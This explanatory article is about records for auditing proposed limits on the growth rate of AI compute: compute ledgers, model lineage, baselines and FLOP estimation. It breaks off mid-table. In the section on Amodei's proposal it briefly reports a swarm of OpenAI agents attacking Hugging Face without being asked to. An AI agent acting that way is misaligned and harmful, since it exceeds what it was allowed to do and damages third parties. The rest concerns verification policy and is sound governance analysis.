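# Compute ledgers and model lineage records for auditing limits on the growth rate of AI

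## What growth-rate limits are and why they depend on records

A growth-rate limit on artificial intelligence (AI) caps how much the computing power behind AI models, or the models' capability, may increase from one period or one model to the next. A fixed threshold, by contrast, stays the same regardless of earlier levels. Companies, researchers and campaigners have proposed growth-rate limits since 2023, mostly arguing that safety work needs time to keep up with more capable models. Applying such a limit requires comparing a current figure with an earlier one, the baseline, and an error in either can change the result.

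### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that a developer uses to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are large, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

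A training run adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on its training material. During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can use to resume after a crash or to start another model. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference.

Many models are built from existing ones. A developer may fine-tune an existing model by training it further on narrower material, or distill it by training a new model on its outputs. In both cases the older model is a parent model, meaning that its weights or outputs went into making another. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, but a distilled model need not contain any of them. Training a distilled model may also use far less compute than training its parent did, so a count that covers only the latest training run can miss most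 of the compute used to produce a model.

### Proposals to limit the rate

The idea appeared in the industry's own policy writing on 22 May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It describes two ways the leading developers might coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project, or everyone could agree that growth in capability at the frontier (among the most capable models of the day) be "limited to a certain rate per year", with a new organisation to back the agreement. It gives no rate and no way of measuring capability. It says that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", but only when discussing a separate idea, an international inspectorate for any project above a set threshold.

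*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from the same year, proposed limiting the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. An OOM is a factor of ten, and 10^0.2 is about 1.58, so the target allows training runs to grow by 58% a year, which is a doubling every 18 months and a factor of 100 each decade. The figure came from the researcher Jaime Sevilla, and the post's author wanted it to work like the 2°C target in climate policy, as a goal that people can share while they disagree about the means. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a little more than threefold.

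To turn the rate into something a model can break, the author fixed a starting point of 10^24 FLOP in 2022. The ceiling for year y is then 10^(24 + 0.2 × (y − 2022)) FLOP, which comes to 6.31 × 10^24 for 2026. The quantity under the ceiling is an "effective training footprint", and its definition reaches back into a model's ancestry:

- A model trained from random weights has the footprint of its own training run.
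- A model built on a pre-trained one inherits the older model's footprint and adds its own.
- A model composed of several others has the sum of their footprints.
- If a major new method cuts the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of any model trained with that method goes up by the same factor.

Commenters on the post raised objections that recur with nearly every later scheme. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a level the ceilings would not have allowed until March 2029. One reader thought this ruined the chances of adoption, because everyone without a GPT-4 would have to accept second-class standing for six years. That reader wanted the ceiling to start from the level of compute already in use. The author replied that setting the baseline at the time of negotiation rewards whoever delays the negotiation. Both points about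 incentives seem right to me, and no starting date avoids both problems.

Another commenter proposed capping the yearly rise in average performance on a set of benchmarks (standard tests), since that would also capture gains from better methods. The commenter later noticed that developers could avoid the cap by moving into fields the benchmarks don't cover. A third worried that if chips improve faster than the limit lets training grow, spare compute will accumulate, and anyone who breaks the limit could use it to leap ahead. The target's 18-month doubling is somewhat faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, which reduces that worry but doesn't eliminate it.

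By August 2026, proposals had shifted from limiting the size of training runs to limiting how companies use their compute. By then, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded with a set of options, described as tentative and developed over "the better part of a week". The simplest is a temporary pause. The next requires each company to devote a minimum share of its compute, for example 70%, to inference for outside customers, and at least, say, 25% to safety research whose results and code it publishes. Because of the publication requirement, a company that used the safety share to advance capabilities would give the gains to its competitors, so the auditor would not have to decide what counts as safety research.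 The safety share would start lower, at perhaps 5%, and rise if the arrangement worked.

With both minimums in force, 5% of a company's compute remains for capabilities research and development. Because this limit is a percentage, a company that triples its total compute may also triple its capabilities research. The group therefore wants the government to measure capability directly and adjust the minimums. It also concedes that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time at lower capability levels, when that time is least valuable.

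Its alternative to the shares is a date-based rule that would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model doing the work had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would constrain companies most when progress is fastest, and the public would probably get to use a model before its developer could use it to help develop the next one. An auditor would have to decide which activity counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible "with some iteration". The last option on its list is a ceiling on assessed risk, such as 1% existential risk a month, rather than a limit on pace.

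### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought growth-rate limits to much wider notice on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. In the second of his three steps, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". That phrase gives no percentage, period or baseline. By pacing, he means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training or technical progress.

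According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies might jointly limit the amount of training compute, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He had in mind a "speed limit" on the last of these, comparable to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he judged such a limit only just possible.

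*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, attacks that comparison. It argues that satellites can count missiles but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. It cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent. The treaty did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. This is a strong argument against remote verification, but it has less force against Amodei's first step, which places evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. He calls this step the key to verifying any pacing commitment. These evaluators can read a company's records, provided that the records exist and have not been falsified.

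At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles include speed limits against full recursive self-improvement and, separately, the pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, while Anthropic adopted 14 days and said it might lengthen the wait. The wait begins when training ends and applies to "each model that advances the frontier", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Applying the rule therefore requires someone to compare the new model with earlier ones and decide whether it is ahead of them.

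### Fixed thresholds

The compute figures already in legislation are thresholds that trigger extra duties, not caps that developers may not cross. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning.

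The EU and California thresholds also stay the same from year to year. Under the 0.2 OOMs target, the ceiling reaches the EU's figure in 2027 and California's in 2032, and keeps rising. An official applying a fixed threshold needs to know the compute behind one model, which may include compute inherited from a parent, but not how large the developer's biggest model was the year before.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of fixed limit. He asked developers to accept "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens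 that actually occur, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's limit would cover gains from better methods, which a compute threshold misses. It would change only when safety research reached its milestone, so two changes might come a month or five years apart. He did not specify a first level or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, though Altman endorsed the idea.

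### Where the proposals stand

None of these rate proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Amodei's November text is an outline for a bill, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets the five principles as a minimum that states could exceed. The Democrats' midterm victories have reopened the debate over AI regulation in Washington, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions, as The Straits Times reported.

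Companies cannot safely agree on limits among themselves either. Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, a court could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if the court found this was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some forms of coordination will need government support.

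### The auditor's question

The records needed to enforce a future rule depend on whether it sets a fixed ceiling for each year or limits growth over a developer's own previous maximum, which most of the proposals leave open. If a developer's largest model in 2025 had a footprint of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the yearly ceilings of the 0.2 OOMs target would allow it up to 6.31 × 10^24 in 2026, more than three times its 2025 footprint. No one would have to establish the 2025 figure unless the new model inherited compute from an older one. A rule that allowed 58% growth over the developer's previous maximum would instead set the 2026 limit at about 3.2 × 10^24. If the developer falsely reported 4 × 10^24 for 2025, this limit would double without any change to the 2026 model.

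A fixed threshold gives a developer a reason to understate its current compute use. If the limit is instead measured from last year's use, the developer also has a reason to overstate that baseline, which is harder to check because the chips are now doing other work and the logs may be gone. If the baseline is the whole industry's frontier, the auditor also depends on the records of companies other than the one under audit. An auditor must therefore establish what they need to know about last year before judging this year's growth, a question that a fixed threshold mostly avoids.

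## What evidence each kind of limit requires

An auditor needs a developer's past records only if the rule includes a past quantity, and writing each rule as a formula shows whether it does. In the table below, C is the compute of one training run, and Cₜ is the compute of the largest run a developer finishes in period t. T is a fixed ceiling, I is the compute a model inherits from its parents, and g is the permitted growth factor, such as 1.58 for 58% a year. C₀ is a published starting level for the year t₀. Y is all the compute a developer uses in a year, U is the part that goes to a qualifying use, and s is the minimum share. In the last row, d is the day a developer uses a model for AI research, e is the day that model finished training, and m is the minimum age.

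| Rule | Formula | Records from the current period | Records from earlier periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a single run | C ≤ T | Compute of every run, with evidence that no run is missing | None, unless the run began earlier |
| Ceiling on cumulative compute | C + I ≤ T | The same, plus the identity of each parent model | Compute of each parent, as far back as the rule counts it |
| Published schedule | C ≤ C₀ × g^(t − t₀) | Compute of every run, and the date it ended | None, unless the run began earlier |
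| Ratio to the developer's own previous maximum | Cₜ ≤ g × Cₜ₋₁ | Compute of every run, with evidence that no run is missing | Evidence that the largest earlier run took place at the stated size |
| Ratio of total yearly compute | Yₜ ≤ g × Yₜ₋₁ | All compute, on owned and rented chips | The previous year's total, with evidence that the work took place |
| Minimum share for a given use | U ÷ Y ≥ s | All compute, and evidence of what the qualifying part did | None |
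| Minimum age of models used in research | d − e ≥ m | Which models did AI research, and when | The date on which each of those models finished training |

Only the two ratio rules compare a developer with its own past. Every measurement of C or Y has some error, which matters most when a developer is close to its limit.

### Completeness and occurrence

These records must support two claims, which financial auditors call completeness and occurrence. Completeness means that nothing that belongs in the record is missing, so a developer that hides a training run makes its record incomplete. Occurrence means that what is recorded happened, in the amount stated. A developer makes a false claim of occurrence if it invents or inflates a run.

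*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI rules in nearly the same way. A verifier has to confirm that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in ones nobody has declared. A developer that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. The paper notes an exception, since a developer could hide a little compute in a declared data centre and a little more in a secret one, and the two small violations could add up.

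Completeness is usually harder to establish because it is a negative claim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a developer produces a verifiable receipt for every workload, then shows that none of the workloads contributed to a forbidden run and that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version that tolerates gaps. A data centre operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms enough of the entries, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

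The share of computing capacity an auditor must account for depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, can perform about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, an auditor would have to account for about 92% of that capacity. With a hundred thousand such chips the figure is above 99%, so a fixed ceiling becomes harder to audit as fleets grow. Gaps also accumulate across years, because a run can stop at a checkpoint and resume months later. In the smaller fleet, two years with 8% unexplained in each could hide a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

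An auditor can leave chips out of the count if they cannot join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but would be too slow for gradients (the weight adjustments that chips exchange during training). Inspectors could confirm the arrangement from the cabling and cameras, without reading any code. However, the slow connections could hamper services that send images or video, which need more bandwidth than text, and they might not block new training methods that need less communication than today's.

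### When a snapshot is enough

A common argument for fixed thresholds is that they need only one compute figure for one model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give reasons to think this figure is easy to get. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, and can estimate it before training starts. A cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model.

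The argument is sound for a ceiling on single runs. Once an auditor knows which runs took place, each run needs one figure, and the developer's previous models don't affect the verdict. But a snapshot can't show which runs took place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty with two fixed thresholds. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce these thresholds, member states would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor what all of them do, at first with inspectors on site.

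The same draft would ban anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, outside monitored facilities. At the sustained speed used above, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the upper level of 10^24 FLOP, so a limit on gathering chips can replace records of their use for that level. The limit does much less for the lower level of 10^22 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in 18 days.

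A snapshot is not enough to check a fixed threshold when inherited compute counts toward it. Heim and Koessler point out that, under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act, the compute total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is material that one model produces for another to learn from, so the evidence for a new model may include records of inference by a different model, perhaps a year earlier and at another company. The relevant records therefore have no fixed start date.

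Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because the measured relationship between compute and performance concerns pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute, and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. The largest addition they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. They accept that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

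A pre-training compute figure seems good enough for a threshold that selects models for closer scrutiny. It isn't enough for a cap, because a developer could avoid the cap by splitting one run into two. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, save a checkpoint, and use the same amount of compute to continue training from that checkpoint in what it calls a new run. Each run complies, but the final model has used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. To prevent this, the rule has to count the compute used to train the parent model, so the auditor also needs the parent's records.

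California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate category in its final version for models made by fine-tuning a covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. The category applied if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. An official would have had to know whether the parent was a covered model but not exactly how much compute it had used, and old records are much more likely to establish the first than the second.

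A fixed threshold can also depend on something other than compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Developers of two models trained with the same compute could therefore have different duties, and an official would have needed a record of the training data to know which threshold applied. Pistillo and colleagues warn that verifying how much biological data a model was trained on may be technically difficult.

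A published schedule sets a ceiling that changes every year, but anyone can work it out from the date. Under *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a new company would face the same ceiling as OpenAI. The only extra evidence needed is the date the run ended, because a run that is too large for 2026 may be lawful in 2027.

If the schedule counts inherited compute, as that target does, the auditor also needs the parent models' records. To apply the target's adjustment for compute-saving methods, an auditor would need to know which methods were used in training, and developers may guard that information more closely than a FLOP total.

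### Shares and ages

A minimum share needs no baseline, since both of its quantities come from the same year. Baker and colleagues observe that rules which require some workload need fewer checks than rules which forbid one. For example, a duty to spend a fixed amount of compute on safety research would only require proof that the research took place. A minimum share is harder to verify because it also depends on the developer's total compute. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 chips and uses 700 of them to serve outside customers, which meets a 70% minimum. If it has another 200 chips that it hasn't declared, the true share is 58%. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the qualifying use took place (occurrence) and that the total leaves nothing out (completeness).

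The auditor also has to know whether the qualifying compute contributed to training. The AI Futures Project points out that an outside customer could use a company's model to generate training data and send it back, or the company could train on logs of its customers' requests. In both cases, compute that looks like external inference would help to build the next model. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, so an auditor would have to check where training data came from as well as how compute was used. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, but it prefers auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

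Most of the evidence for the safety share would be public because companies would publish that work, though they could ask permission to withhold some details. The auditors would still see the full records of the work, and would have to make sure that any progress in capabilities was published.

The minimum-age rule requires one past date for each model. A developer gains by backdating it, but a date is easier to protect than a quantity. If the developer registers a model on the day its training ends, nobody has to reconstruct the date nine months later. The rule would still have to state whether a month of further fine-tuning resets the model's age. The log of research use will probably be harder to audit, because what counts as AI research is open to dispute. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the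 rule too complex or too easy to game.

### The double burden of a ratio rule

Under a ratio rule, a developer gains by understating its current compute and overstating its past compute. The auditor must therefore establish completeness for the current period (no runs were left out) and occurrence for the earlier one (the recorded runs took place). The opposite errors do not help the developer pass this year's audit. For example, leaving out a large run from last year only lowers this year's cap.

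The compute a developer reports this year becomes its baseline for next year, so it can raise its next cap by reporting more than it used. An auditor who checks only for unreported compute will miss this. Suppose the baseline is 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the growth factor is 1.58, so this year's cap is 1.58 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but reports 1.58 × 10^26. Its training run is within the cap, and a search for hidden chips would find nothing, but its cap for the following year will be 2.50 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.90 × 10^26.

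The false figure then becomes very hard to find. If the developer uses its full new cap, it actually trains a model with 2.50 × 10^26 FLOP. An auditor who checks only the previous year will confirm that run and approve a cap of 3.94 × 10^26 for the year after. With honest reports, the cap would have been at most 3.00 × 10^26. Auditors can prevent this by testing each figure in both directions in the year it belongs to, while the logs and checkpoints still exist. Otherwise they have to trace the chain of baselines back to one that somebody verified.

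How much evidence an auditor needs about past compute depends on the quantity the rule uses. If the rule uses a developer's previous maximum, one well-documented run is enough. If it uses total yearly compute, the auditor needs evidence for the sum of many separate jobs, some of them run on rented chips. For the rented part, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, or to accredited auditors, with billing and utilisation records as support. Providers would probably also need to share information, because a customer could spread its work among several of them.

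The proposal concerns export controls, but the same reports would give an auditor a yearly figure from outside the developer, which the developer could falsify only with a provider's help. Developers that run their own data centres have no provider to report on them.

A regulator could also limit growth in computing capacity instead of growth in its use. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on the computing power an actor owns requires no records of what the chips did. The verifier only has to collect declarations of ownership and confirm that there are no large undeclared clusters. A limit on the ratio between the capacity a company owns in two different years would also require no usage records for either year, and purchase records would help establish what the company owned in the earlier year. But this limit would restrict serving customers as much as training, and a developer could avoid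 it by renting chips unless the rule counted those too.

### Why under-reporting still pays

A ratio rule may discourage some under-reporting by itself, since a developer that reports less compute this year gets a lower cap next year. The table gives four cases in units of 10^26 FLOP, all with a baseline of 1.0 and a current cap of 1.58.

| Developer's conduct | Compute used | Compute reported | Next year's cap |
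|---|---|---|---|
| Trains at the cap and reports honestly | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| Exceeds the cap and hides the excess | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| Stays below the cap and inflates its report | 1.20 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| Exceeds the cap and reports honestly, if the excess counts | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.16 |

A developer that uses 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP but reports 1.58 × 10^26 gets a next cap of 2.50 × 10^26. The false report doesn't reduce its future allowance, even though a baseline of 2.0 × 10^26 would give a cap of 3.16 × 10^26, which is 0.66 × 10^26 higher. Reporting the true figure would have meant admitting a violation, and a sensible regulator would not let an unlawful run raise the baseline.

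The cheating developer should be compared with a compliant one, which trains at the cap, reports 1.58 × 10^26 FLOP, and gets the same 2.50 × 10^26 FLOP allowance for the next year. The cheating developer therefore gains 0.42 × 10^26 FLOP now without reducing its later allowance. If it exceeds its cap by the same 27% every year, it stays about six months ahead of where the rule would have put it. Under-reporting would reduce the next allowance only for a developer below its cap, which has no excess to hide. Deterrence has to come from the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, as it does under a fixed ceiling. The first three developers in the table also file identical reports, so an auditor can't tell them apart without evidence from outside the report.

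### Choosing between a ratio and a schedule

The best reason to accept the extra burden is that a ratio rule limits each developer relative to its own previous model. A schedule restrains the leading companies but may leave everyone else free to make very large jumps. Under the 2026 ceiling of 6.31 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer whose largest 2025 model used 2 × 10^22 FLOP could increase its training compute more than 300-fold in a year. OpenAI's 2023 suggestion to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability would not prevent this either, since a company can catch up without moving the frontier. If the concern is that a developer has tried its safety methods only on much weaker models, its own previous model is the right comparison.

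The adaptation has drawbacks apart from record-keeping. A new company has a baseline of zero, so a cap of 158% of its baseline would also be zero. The rule therefore needs a floor, T, making the cap the larger of T and g × Cₜ₋₁. The floor would also reduce auditing, because a developer that stays below T needs no history. Above the floor, smaller companies would find it hard to overtake larger ones. A developer with 1% of the leader's compute would need ten years at the maximum rate just to reach the leader's present level.

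Baselines would also become valuable in themselves, so a company might buy another company for its baseline, or carry out a large, pointless training run to keep its own from falling. An audit that checks only whether runs took place would not catch the pointless run.

A ratio rule could also make favouritism easier. The AI Futures Project likes compute limits partly because they apply equally to all frontier companies, and because a bribe to ignore a violation is easier to expose than a biased judgement of risk. Under a ratio rule, each company's cap depends on a past figure that an official has accepted, so a generous decision about one company's baseline would benefit it for years.

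A schedule or a fixed ceiling requires auditors to trust fewer records, and it gives a developer a reason to understate its compute but not to overstate it. However, the levels can go out of date. Pistillo and colleagues expect compute thresholds to need revision because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less compute, and the AI Act authorises the European Commission to amend its threshold. The evidence for a revision concerns the whole field, so a company would gain little by falsifying its own history.

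A regulator that wants limits suited to each developer could compromise by auditing every developer's baseline once and then applying a schedule to it. If B is the audited baseline, the cap at time t is B × g^(t − t₀), whatever the developer trains or reports in later years. Inflated reports and pointless training runs in those years would therefore not raise the cap. An error in B would carry into every later cap, but auditors could examine that one figure much more thoroughly than a new baseline every year.

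## Measuring compute and entering it in a ledger

Auditors need compute figures that somebody else can recalculate, whether they set one baseline or a new one every year. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains how to estimate a training run's compute from the chips that ran it or from the model's design. Both methods give only estimates, because driver settings and the software that turns a program into chip instructions affect how many operations the chips perform.

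### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

1. Count the chips in the run. If the number changed along the way, calculate each period separately and add the results.
2. Look up the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in a 16-bit format.
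3. Measure the running time in seconds.
4. Find the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. In its guidelines on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a model trained for 370,000 H100 chip-hours. It assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 20% would give 2.6 × 10^23, and 60% would give nearly 8 × 10^23.

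The number format used in training also affects the compute count. Chips perform about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and the Commission counts operations the same way at any precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double its compute with the same chips, which would break a 58% growth limit. If it falsely records last year's training as 8-bit, it doubles the baseline against which its growth is measured.

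Sometimes a chip trains one model in 16-bit while running another in 8-bit, and the utilisation reading can't separate the two. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smaller format. This may overstate the compute, but they consider that the cautious choice for a threshold. Under a ratio rule, however, any overstatement of the earlier year's compute would raise the developer's cap.

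The hardware method works for any training technique, including unpublished ones. For the same reason, it can't show which technique used the compute. It also misses chips the developer doesn't control, such as those running another company's model that the developer pays to query.

### Counting from the model

For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, the calculation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

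To process a token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter (weight). Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more operations per parameter, so training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

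This method can go wrong in several ways:

- **Inactive parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If a tenth of them are active, counting them all overstates the compute tenfold.
- **Repeated data.** Tokens count each time the model sees them. One model in the Commission's guidelines went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its token count is about 10 trillion.
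- **Long texts.** The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of each text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.
- **Frozen parameters.** Developers sometimes train only part of a model. Each parameter they hold fixed costs about 4 operations per token instead of 6.

The developer has to disclose the model's design and the size of its training data before anyone can check this calculation, and it probably guards those details more closely than its chip use. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators for this reason, and because it is simple and works regardless of technique.

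### Using each count to check the other

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates. In a comparison of 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. Earlier work found up to twofold differences when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. The JRC report suggests treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules.

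That tolerance may be adequate for a threshold that most models are far above or below, but it is far too loose for a growth limit of 1.58, because a factor of two is more than a whole year's permitted growth. An auditor checking growth would have to ask for explanations of much smaller gaps, perhaps 10%.

The report also suggests using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which lies closer to the lower one. If the true figure is 1.5 × 10^26 and the developer understates one estimate by a third, the mean falls to 1.2 × 10^26. Finding out why the estimates differ would be safer than averaging them.

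The two estimates can also agree without confirming each other, because developers often calculate utilisation from the tokens they process per second. They multiply that number by 6 × parameters to get operations per second, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. When they put this utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the peak speed and the time cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two estimates then match exactly, even if the token count is false.

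The comparison is useful only if the utilisation figure comes from somewhere else, such as the chips' activity logs. Estimates from these logs may be somewhat higher, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and then recalculate them. The Commission does not require developers to count this repeated work, so an auditor should subtract it before comparing. Erben and colleagues also suggest a third estimate based on the electricity used in training.

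All of these figures come from the developer, who could falsify them so that they agree with each other. Cloud providers can supply some outside evidence. Heim, Fist and colleagues conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers' billing and basic technical data can probably show whether a customer ran a large training job and how much compute it used. Finding out more detail, such as what data the customer trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data.

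If a developer runs its own data centres, an auditor could at least compare the declared number of chips with public sources. Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) describes a dataset on the performance, chip type, location and estimated power draw of large clusters.

### What a ledger entry contains

The JRC report's list of documents that developers should keep already includes most of the fields a compute ledger needs. It covers the cluster used in each phase of training, the utilisation, the duration, the model's design and the estimation method with its assumptions. For a growth-rate limit, the ledger must also record the parent models and the resulting checkpoint, so that an auditor can connect entries from different years.

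The table shows a possible entry for an invented training run.

| Field | What the developer enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and any interruptions | 1 January to 31 March 2026, no interruptions |
| Cluster | Site, owner, chip type and number of chips used | 48,800 of the 100,000 H100s at a rented site |
| Chip-hours | Chips × hours, from the software that assigns jobs to chips | 105.4 million |
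| Purpose | Pre-training, fine-tuning, inference, experiment or another category | Pre-training |
| Resulting checkpoint | An identifier for the saved weights | Final checkpoint of Model B |
| Parents | Every model whose weights or outputs went into this one | None |
| Method, from hardware | Peak speed, number format, utilisation and its source | 9.89 × 10^14 a second, 16-bit, 40% from activity logs |
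| Method, from the model | Active parameters and tokens processed | 500 billion and 50 trillion |
| Result | Compute by each method | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP by both |
| Error | The likely margin and its main cause | ±10%, mostly from utilisation |

The developer should enter the inputs as well as the result, because rules differ on which compute counts. For example, the Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discarded. Erben and colleagues would generally leave it out. If a regulator changes its definition between two years, an auditor can recalculate both years only if the ledger has separate entries rather than just totals. The auditor can use the ledger to work out how much compute a model inherits from its parents only if the parents are on record.

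A ledger also needs entries for work that a rule exempts. The Commission lets developers leave out safety tests and failed experiments when they add up a model's training compute. But these jobs still use chips, and without entries for them, an auditor couldn't tell their chip-hours from those of a hidden training run.

Erben and colleagues think regulators should accept averages instead of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Averages are good enough to estimate the size of a declared run, but they are less suitable for finding a hidden one, because the unexplained hours are a small difference between large numbers. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to submit averages and keep the individual logs for an auditor to sample.

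### Reconciling the entries with total capacity

To check that nothing is missing, an auditor adds up all the entries and compares the sum with what the chips could have done. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s for 90 days, the period in the example above. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster could perform

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The cluster is a realistic size. xAI had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis in July 2024, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives the same number of chips for GPT-6 Astra.

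The developer declares the training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and says inference took 40% of the chip-hours and another 5% were idle. The last column below gives the compute each block of hours could supply if the developer used it for training at 40% utilisation.

| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share | Possible training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
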